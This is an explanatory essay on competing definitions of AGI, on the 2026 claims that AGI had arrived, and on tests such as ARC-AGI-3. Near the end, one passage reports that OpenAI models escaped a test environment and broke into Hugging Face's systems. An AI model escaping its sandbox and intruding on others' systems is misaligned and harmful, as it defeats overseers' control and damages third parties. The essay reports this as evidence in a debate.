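# Are AI systems near artificial general intelligence, and will their understanding of the physical world advance quickly?

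## What do "AGI" and "three-dimensional understanding" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad competence at about human level. Researchers roughly agree on that, but they disagree about how broad the competence must be, which humans to compare it with, whether the system must keep learning after its release, and whether it needs any skill with physical things. In September 2026, senior figures at Nvidia and OpenAI said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that they named no definition, test or threshold.

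People who reject the claim often point out that machines still struggle in homes and on roads. In their view, machines lack embodied three-dimensional understanding, which is the ability to perceive the layout of a physical scene, predict how it will change and act in it through a body. Definitions of AGI differ on whether it requires this ability, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

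### From a banner to a business goal

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. That book emphasized learning. An AGI would solve problems that it did not know about when its makers built it.

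Outsiders took up the term "AGI". In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in *Scientific American*, Musser calls it the banner of a small community that held on through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the field had lost money and interest. Goertzel remembers that colleagues considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines a "nutcase". The community expected machines to pass human level and reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields.

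Companies gave the term AGI its current prominence. OpenAI made AGI its official mission in a charter, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (April 2018). OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". By 2026 the company had moved somewhat away from the term. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that a new statement of principles by its chief executive, Sam Altman, gives AGI less prominence than the charter did.

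The meaning of AGI has shifted over time. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or else wonder whether the machine is conscious. He distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were barely articulate but general. On that basis, he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed. Most of the definitions below are stricter.

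### Five definitions

The widest definition is not specific to humans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would fit a fly, a robot or a chatbot as well as a person. They condensed many existing definitions into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then expressed it mathematically.

An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward. Their own example is a coin game. Two 50-cent coins go up, the player guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are badly biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Add up all the rewards an agent can expect in one environment and the result is its value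 there, V, which Legg and Hutter scale so that it never exceeds 1. The overall score adds up these values across every environment that a computer program could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, the sum runs over all environments, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth.

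Some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

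*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Veness (2011) admit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approximate the true score, so a usable test takes further work. The score also has no pass mark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses the score to define "progress", notes that two agents with similar scores may be good at quite different things.

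Physical skill counts in this scheme, but it isn't treated specially. A kitchen is one of infinitely many environments, and describing it would take a long program, so success there would presumably add almost nothing to the total by itself.

A definition that rewards achievement leaves open how the agent came by its ability, and for Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that is the heart of the matter. A developer with unlimited training data can "buy" any level of skill at a given task. When a person plays chess well we rightly infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a chess program, where the intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, leaving out the weights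 that his full version attaches to each task:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalisation ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

The numerator is large when a task differs greatly from anything the system has encountered, and the denominator is large when the system needed a lot of built-in knowledge or practice to master the task. Researchers use "sample efficiency" to describe how little practice a system needs, regardless of its built-in knowledge. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) concludes that, under this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree, with no point at which a system suddenly has it.

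Chollet built a set of puzzles along these lines, which later led to ARC-AGI-3, the test that appears in the claims of 2026. His definition does not single out physical skill, but he lists domestic robots and level-5 driving (driving without a human at the wheel in any conditions a human could manage) among the fields that need flexible systems. Physical tasks are therefore one more area where a system could show fast learning.

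Neither formula tells a newspaper reader whether a given product is an AGI. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, replaced the yes-or-no question with a grid. One side records generality, either narrow or general. The other records performance against adults who have the skill in question:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
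- Competent: at least the 50th percentile
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A system's general rating depends on its minimum performance over most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" and placed no system at any higher general level, though those ratings are now out of date. They thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI".

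Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI, though the ability to learn new skills is. A fully self-driving car would therefore stay in the *narrow* column, at or near the top, however well it drove.

The grid is weakest in how it defines "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it treats generality as either/or, and they propose five levels of breadth instead. Morris and colleagues also leave the list of tasks open and decline to specify what share of it a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests, and that test selection, certification of results and later revisions all remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the grid.

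Psychology has a list of abilities that would help to fill that gap. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of mental skill. It takes its abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities according to which test results rise and fall together. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 percentage points, divided among narrower abilities, and a score of 100% means AGI. The method specifies tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand, but two graders may give different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

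| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores in this table are from 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so 57% shouldn't be taken as the state of the art, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses these scores. The pattern of scores across abilities is more interesting than the total. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "jagged" because scores are high where training data are abundant and zero for storing new experience. They also warn that the total can hide a missing ability behind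 strong ones.

They leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. The theory they draw on also covers tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model* lists. Google DeepMind's later framework includes motor movements, grouped with speech and text under the production of outputs, one of its ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system on each faculty with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems.

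The last definition is based on work rather than the structure of the mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a demanding standard, which Morris and colleagues match to their "Virtuoso" level. Unlike the other definitions, it has a natural unit of measurement, economic value. But some signs of intelligence have no clear economic value, and a system able to do a job may never be given it for legal or social reasons.

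Judging an AI by the money it makes can also overstate its intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

OpenAI's charter does not specify whether "economically valuable work" includes manual work such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues note that the phrase might well imply robots, but they doubt that OpenAI meant it that way, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The meaning of "most" also matters, because manual labour's share of work depends on whether it is measured by hours worked, wages or number of occupations.

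### Perceiving, predicting and acting

"Embodied three-dimensional understanding" also needs a careful definition, because people use "understands the physical world" for at least three different abilities. A shirt crumpled on a table can illustrate the differences.

Perceiving a shirt on a table means working out the layout of the scene from sensor data: where the collar is, which sleeve lies underneath, and how far away the table's edge is. This is harder than naming the object because a flat image does not record depth, so a small shirt nearby and a large one farther away can look identical, and because the folds hide much of the cloth.

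Prediction means working out what the scene will look like next, usually given some action. For example, a system might predict whether a gripper that lifts a shirt's left cuff will free the sleeve or drag the whole shirt along. The answer depends on weight, friction and stiffness, which a single image does not show. Engineers call a learned predictor of this kind a world model.

To act is to choose and carry out movements that bring about a folded shirt, in real time and with a particular body.

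Legg and Hutter's notation separates perception, prediction and action quite exactly. Their agent receives only observations from the environment μ, and it can form hypotheses about which μ produced them. Perception estimates the present state of the scene from those observations, prediction is the agent's working guess at μ, and action is π, the rule that picks the next move. A developer can build or train one of these without the others.

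Some familiar machines can perceive a scene, predict what will happen in it, or act on it, but cannot do all three. A laser scanner measures a room to within millimetres but cannot predict what will happen if someone pulls the tablecloth. A physics simulator computes how a ball will bounce once a programmer has typed in its position and speed, but it cannot read either from a photograph. An old-fashioned factory arm repeats a weld thousands of times but cannot perceive the car door, so if the door is moved by a hand's breadth, the arm still welds in the original place.

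The gap before action is the widest, for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. One is that errors accumulate. If folding a shirt took fifty movements and each one succeeded 98% of the time, with no chance to correct a slip, the whole fold would succeed in about 36% of attempts. A good robot does correct its slips, but it then has to handle a shirt that its own mistakes have crumpled in ways its training may never have included. Another reason is that actions often have to be fast. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must identify a hazard and do so quickly. A correct answer that arrives two seconds late can still lead to a collision.

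Tests for chatbots mostly cover the first two parts. Much of their content is spatial reasoning, which means reasoning about position, size, distance, orientation and movement. In the battery of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, a model must determine whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window, whether a video is physically plausible, and which path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase it is shown. GPT-5 scored zero on the group of visual reasoning tasks that includes the zipper question. Full marks there would have shown only that a model can identify the right path, not that it can close the suitcase.

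Evidence about a system's perception, prediction or action is weak evidence about the other two, because the three are not stages that build from perception up to action. A person can catch a ball by running so that it stays at a steady angle in view, without working out where it will land, so some skilled action needs very little prediction. Similarly, a robot that folds one brand of shirt on one table may have learned a routine that involves little knowledge of cloth in general.

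### One invented system, judged five times

Imagine a system that passes expert examinations in law, medicine and mathematics. Each night it loses whatever its users taught it that day. Connected to a good pair of robot arms, it cannot fold a shirt. (Suppose, generously, that it has every other mental ability that a well-educated adult has.)

| Definition | Does the shirt matter? | Does the forgetting matter? | Verdict |
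|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: goals in many environments | Barely; one environment of very many | Yes, wherever success depends on earlier days | None; there is a score but no pass mark |
| Chollet: efficient learning | Only if the chosen tasks include it | Yes; the same lesson costs practice again every day | Weak, whatever the examination results |
| Morris and colleagues: breadth and performance | No | Yes; learning new skills is a prerequisite | Probably "Emerging AGI", with expert results on some tasks |
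| Hendrycks and colleagues: human abilities | No, unless poor vision is the cause | Yes; it costs all 10 points for memory storage | 90% at best, so not AGI |
| OpenAI: economically valuable work | Only if "most" work includes manual work | Yes, in any job that builds on last week | Open until someone measures it at work |

The shirt example has almost no bearing on whether AI meets any of the five definitions, because none of them plainly requires physical skill. A critic who argues against AGI on the basis of household chores is using a different definition, even if he doesn't say so. For example, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the 2026 claims, has proposed cooking in an arbitrary kitchen as one of his tests.

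The forgetting does far more damage. It lowers the system's standing on all five, and hardly any examination would reveal it. A new clerk who needs two hours to learn an office's filing rules spends those two hours once. The system would need two hours every morning, or 500 hours over a year of 250 working days, and on Chollet's definition all of those hours belong at the bottom of the fraction. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, a system that scores 90% in total but zero for memory storage, and describe it as functionally impaired by "amnesia".

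An engineer might try to repair this by having the system write down each evening what it has learned and read its notes the next morning. It is debatable whether the system would then have learned anything. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, so good notes would improve its results, although they concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues would give the notes less credit, because they class such repairs as "capability contortions", in which a strong ability covers for a missing one. They expect the best-known of these, giving the model ever longer texts to keep in context, to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

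## Who says AGI has arrived, and how does their argument run?

People who say AGI has arrived make claims of very different strength. "AGI is here" means some existing system already meets a definition of AGI. "The AGI era has begun" is weaker, since an era can begin before any single system qualifies. "Superintelligence has arrived" is far stronger than either.

| Claimant | Date | Claim | Standard offered | Commercial interest |
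|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | 2023 | AGI is here | Generality, even with modest skill | Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google |
| Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks | February 2026 | AGI is here | Abilities as broad and deep as an individual person's | None obvious; all four are university academics |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | March and September 2026 | AGI is here | None in September | Nvidia sells the chips that train AI models |
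| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | The AGI era has begun | None | OpenAI sells the model in question |
| Elon Musk | November 2026 | Superintelligence has arrived | None | He has invested heavily in AI |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | November 2026 | Superintelligence is on its way | None | He runs Meta's AI laboratory |

### What the company leaders said

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. But he leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

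Brockman expressed a private belief that AGI is here and made a looser public statement about an era. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not formally claim either in its launch materials. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, which Siegler quotes.

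Brockman's main reason was computer use. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks the AGI era could be said to start with a model that operates a computer as a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether a model that writes notes to itself is enough, or whether AGI needs a model that keeps learning. Brockman answered that how a system stores its memories is a detail, as long as it learns from its users and adapts to them. By that standard, a good notes file would largely make up for the forgetting that counts heavily against a system under stricter definitions of AGI.

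Brockman could have applied the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, comes fairly close to that definition. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the launch announcement and Astra's safety documentation. The newsletter concedes that the omission proves nothing by itself, and GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an independent version of the test.

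Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter than Brockman, posting three days after the launch that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) reported the post in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, along with Huang's statement that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come. His claim about AGI may be true, but it adds little evidence, because Nvidia sells chips and he would have a reason to make the claim either way.

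Huang's record supports that caution. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports that he had already announced in March that AGI had arrived, when he pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, a software agent, and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company (though not Nvidia). On an earnings call between the two announcements, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, although a system that can do only certain tasks is not general.

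The claims about superintelligence came in November, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. Musk posted on 22 November: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*). "Singularity" refers to a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up technological change. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk's post named no model that had reached superintelligence and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied by pointing to the limits of cars and robots.

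Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on the same day that "Superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*, treats this as a warning that humanity may lose control. Wang was predicting superintelligence rather than saying it had already arrived, and he asked for more work on safety. Mint summarises his reasoning. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 achieved a top score on a hard school mathematics competition, and over the next two years AI improved at coding, computer security and independent work. Wang expects similar progress to follow the new mathematical result, because he thinks that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle and that the remaining ones are specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments.

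That list weakens the case for a quick arrival. A computer can check a proof or run a program in moments, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Outlook India quotes Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Wang's employer, Meta, defining superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Even a great proof doesn't show that a system meets that high bar, because it is evidence only about mathematics.

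### What a declaration of AGI is worth to OpenAI

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have changed what Microsoft and OpenAI owed each other. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

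Such a contract needs a way to tell when AGI has arrived, and the charter's definition was too vague for that. The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies announced a different procedure, under which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

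In February 2026 the companies said that these terms still stood, but on 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced an agreement that replaced them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is 20%, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026).

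Declaring AGI therefore appears to have no remaining effect under the contract. Microsoft's announcement does not use the term "AGI", so Willison, Quartz and The Decoder inferred this from the fixed dates and the phrase about technology progress. Brockman confirmed it in September, when he told reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

Tech Trenches emphasizes the 129 days between the new agreement and the "AGI era" briefing. That order of events counts against the simplest suspicion, that OpenAI declared AGI to escape its obligations, even though the timing looks convenient. Under the old terms, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration and Microsoft had every reason to contest one. By September, OpenAI had no obligations left to escape by declaring AGI. It still had the ordinary motive to promote a new product, and the new agreement had removed a check on such claims,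 so Brockman could welcome an AGI era without putting his claim to a panel of experts.

OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

### Earlier claims that few accepted

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI already existed, judging systems by their generality rather than their skill. A Google DeepMind grid published that year rated similar systems "Emerging AGI". Both positions treat ChatGPT and its rivals as general but weak, and they differ over whether such systems should be called "AGI" without a qualifier. Most later writers have required more skill before using the term.

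The Turing test has had a similar history. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people could not distinguish it from a human in written conversation. Long before today's models, some people reported that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, and critics replied that it had exploited gullible judges. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Few people concluded that AGI had arrived, and many decided instead that the test was too easy.

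Changing the test may be a sensible correction, because conversation turned out to need less intelligence than Turing supposed. It may also be that people will revise any test a machine passes. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, all at the same university, hold something like the second view, and they asked what standard we apply to each other.

### The argument of Chen and colleagues

Chen is a philosopher of science, and his co-authors work on machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They published their essay as an invited comment in *Nature*. Erika Johnson, who describes it for the University of California, reports its main steps, and Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes its definition before criticising it. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

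1. General intelligence means having cognitive abilities of sufficient breadth and depth, and clear cases, above all individual people, show how much is sufficient.
2. It therefore cannot require what intelligent individuals lack, such as perfect knowledge or mastery of every task. Nor does it require a mind built like ours.
3. We judge that other people have general intelligence from what they can do, so we should accept the same kind of evidence from machines.
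4. The leading language models do things that we would accept as sufficient evidence in a person.
5. General intelligence explains these achievements better than memorised patterns or trickery do.
6. So the leading language models have general intelligence.

Breadth here means ability in several domains, and the essay lists mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. Depth means performing strongly in them. A chess program, for example, has depth but not breadth, because it performs strongly in only one domain.

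The essay argues mostly by rejecting supposed requirements for general intelligence, always by pointing to an intelligent creature that doesn't meet them. It answers critics who say that language models state falsehoods with confidence by noting that people have false memories and biases too. To the objection that models cannot do everything, it replies that no human can control eight arms independently, as an octopus does. It cites Stephen Hawking in reply to those who say intelligence requires a body. It also rejects some business demands, such as perfect reliability and instant learning, because we don't expect them of a person.

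Each example shows that someone can lack one ability and still be intelligent, but it doesn't follow that something could lack them all at once and still be intelligent. A person with severe amnesia may reason well, and so may someone who is paralysed or who often misremembers, but a language model might have all three deficits. We are so sure of each person's intelligence partly because their other abilities are intact.

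The positive evidence comes in tiers of increasing difficulty, because Chen and colleagues do not think that any single test could settle the matter:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, problem solving at the level of a doctorate in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries

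They conclude that leading models have reached the first two levels. They argue that general intelligence doesn't require the superhuman level, since hardly any human reaches it. As Chen puts it, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too."

Philosophers call the step from evidence to ability an inference to the best explanation. Suppose a new colleague fixes the accounts, drafts a contract and explains a joke in a foreign film. Nobody examines her brain. We conclude that she is generally intelligent, because the alternatives (luck, or answers that she learned by heart) would explain one of these feats but hardly all of them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, expresses how much any one result should move us:

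odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result with general ability ÷ chance of the result without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has about a 90% chance of passing an exam whose questions were in its training data, whether or not it has general ability. Passing then doesn't change the odds that it has general ability. If the questions are new, the chance of passing might be 60% with general ability and 5% without, and passing multiplies the odds of general ability by 12 (60/5). The case for AGI therefore depends less on how hard the tests are than on whether a system without general intelligence could have passed them.

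The tiers rank tasks by how hard people find them. A person who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly also follow simple instructions and keep track of a long errand, so we can infer many untested abilities from success at the expert level. We can't safely do the same for a machine. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited by Outlook India, says that current systems can solve advanced mathematics problems and still make basic errors in multi-step projects. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same jaggedness. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

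Chen and colleagues could rightly answer that one such failure proves little, because they do not require mastery of every task. Many such failures would weaken their argument more, by showing that the model's abilities are narrower than its exam results suggest.

### Is test success the same as flexibility?

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied briefly in *Nature* and at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions. Developers also train models on the tests themselves or on closely similar material. By Bayes' rule, passing is then weak evidence of general ability, because a model without it would also have a good chance of passing.

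Their best example is a medical study by Gu and colleagues (2025), which found that models stayed accurate on health questions even when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A model that gives the right diagnosis without the crucial information must have used some other clue, perhaps in the wording, that a real patient would not supply.

The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. The reply cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but this projection depends on what firms choose to automate as well as on what AI can do. It also cites studies from 2023 which found that AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, but models have improved a great deal since then. Chen and colleagues would add that profit is at most a result of intelligence,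 since an able person may earn nothing.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly answer this objection. The test places a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so stored answers help much less than in an exam. Astra scored 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves and 62.7% without it, and memorisation alone explains neither score well. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound. Live Science reports that two Stanford researchers also suspected OpenAI of repeatedly adjusting its test set-ups to find the best scores, after several of its published figures for Astra changed around the launch. The gap between tests and flexible behaviour has narrowed, but the objection still applies to general conclusions drawn from tests.

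Some of the reply's evidence has gone out of date faster. The critics played down AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because they mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis is famous, so if the announced proof stands, the critics can no longer say that AI contributes only to minor problems in mathematics, though they can still say that mathematics is one field. They also wrote that language models lack persistent goals. In July 2026, news emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was unwelcome evidence that models can pursue a goal persistently, though people had set their original task.

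### Does it matter how the behaviour comes about?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues next object that similar behaviour can have quite different causes, which would be a problem even if the tests were perfect. In 1964 the psychologists Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds then sorted pictures they had never seen, but nobody takes this as proof that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

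A more recent experiment compared humans and language models as judges of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, the humans often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models gave firm verdicts even when the input included a warning about the uncertainty. The critics infer that the models were producing plausible text, while the humans were weighing evidence.

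As it stands, the objection does not refute Chen and colleagues, who accept that machines may be intelligent without working as we do. The difference in causes matters if it leads to different behaviour in some situations, as it does in both examples. The pigeon's skill does not extend beyond its training, and the models' confidence differed visibly from the humans'. The result of the news experiment is therefore best understood as a behavioural failure on a task that ordinary accuracy scores did not cover.

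That makes it possible to check whether newer models still fail. Astra seems to state fewer falsehoods than its predecessor. The rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% in OpenAI's internal tests and from 92% to 51% in tests by Artificial Analysis. The two sets of tests clearly measure different things, since Astra's rate is twelve times as high in the second, where the weakness is still large.

### Have the claimants weakened the definition?

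Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that recent claims that AGI has arrived succeed only by changing what the term means. They say it originally meant flexible competence across many environments, with reliable performance in new situations and goals the system pursues on its own, and that later writers, often with money at stake, replaced this with test scores or economic output.

The history partly supports them, since Gubrud and Goertzel asked for great breadth and for learning in their early accounts of AGI. Chen and colleagues do not include learning after release in their list of domains. They are right to reject "instant learning" as an unfair demand, but a standard based on ordinary people ought to include learning a routine slowly and remembering it the next week, because almost everyone can do that.

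However, there was never a single original standard to weaken. The critics rely on Legg and Hutter's formula, which has no pass mark. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, draws a more consistent conclusion in Information Age. On the public evidence, she does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. By the same reasoning, nobody could show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

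### Salvaggio's objection to functionalism

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, challenges the assumption that behaviour is the right evidence of intelligence. He calls this assumption functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Philosophers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, including its links to other internal states. By that definition, a giant table of stored replies would not qualify as a mind, however convincing its replies were. The view Salvaggio criticises is closer to behaviourism, which ignores what happens inside the machine.

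His main objection is that the argument is circular. Engineers build language models to produce text that resembles the work of a thinking person, so treating that resemblance as evidence of thought uses the same standard to build the machine and to judge it. He suggests saying that a model which passes a bar examination "behaves as if it knows the law", and leaving open whether it knows anything.

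Salvaggio's criticism is strong for conversation, consolation and advice, where sounding right is much of what the training rewards. It is weaker where the output can be checked independently. He accepts this for code, which can be tested by running it, and says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Formally checked proofs are similar. His criticism therefore undermines only some of the evidence in the expert tier.

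He also defines intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, through an impulse to produce doubt and resolve it. He admits that no outside observer can see such a state in a machine or in another person. We trust other people because we can question their reasons and confer with them over time. But he bases his verdict on machines partly on behaviour, saying that current systems do not even act as if they know the law, particularly when it comes to valuing truth. Evidence about how models handle legal work could count against that claim. A research head at Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, said that Astra "surfaces unsupported assumptions" as a discerning lawyer would. OpenAI published this praise in its own launch announcement, so lawyers with no commercial interest would need to test Astra to show whether the praise is accurate.

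## What have the strongest systems achieved on tests and in mathematics?

The best evidence for AGI comes from results that outsiders can check without trusting a model or its maker. The two strongest are from 2026. Several models learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

### Learning a game without instructions

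The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test made of 135 small computer games. The foundation's co-founder François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide.

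In a game of this kind, pressing a key might make a grey block slide left until it hits a wall. Another key moves it up. When the block touches a red cell, it jumps back to the start. A hollow square in one corner is the same size as the block, so the player guesses that the block belongs there and plans a route around the red cell. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and make a plan. Later levels combine these rules with new ones.

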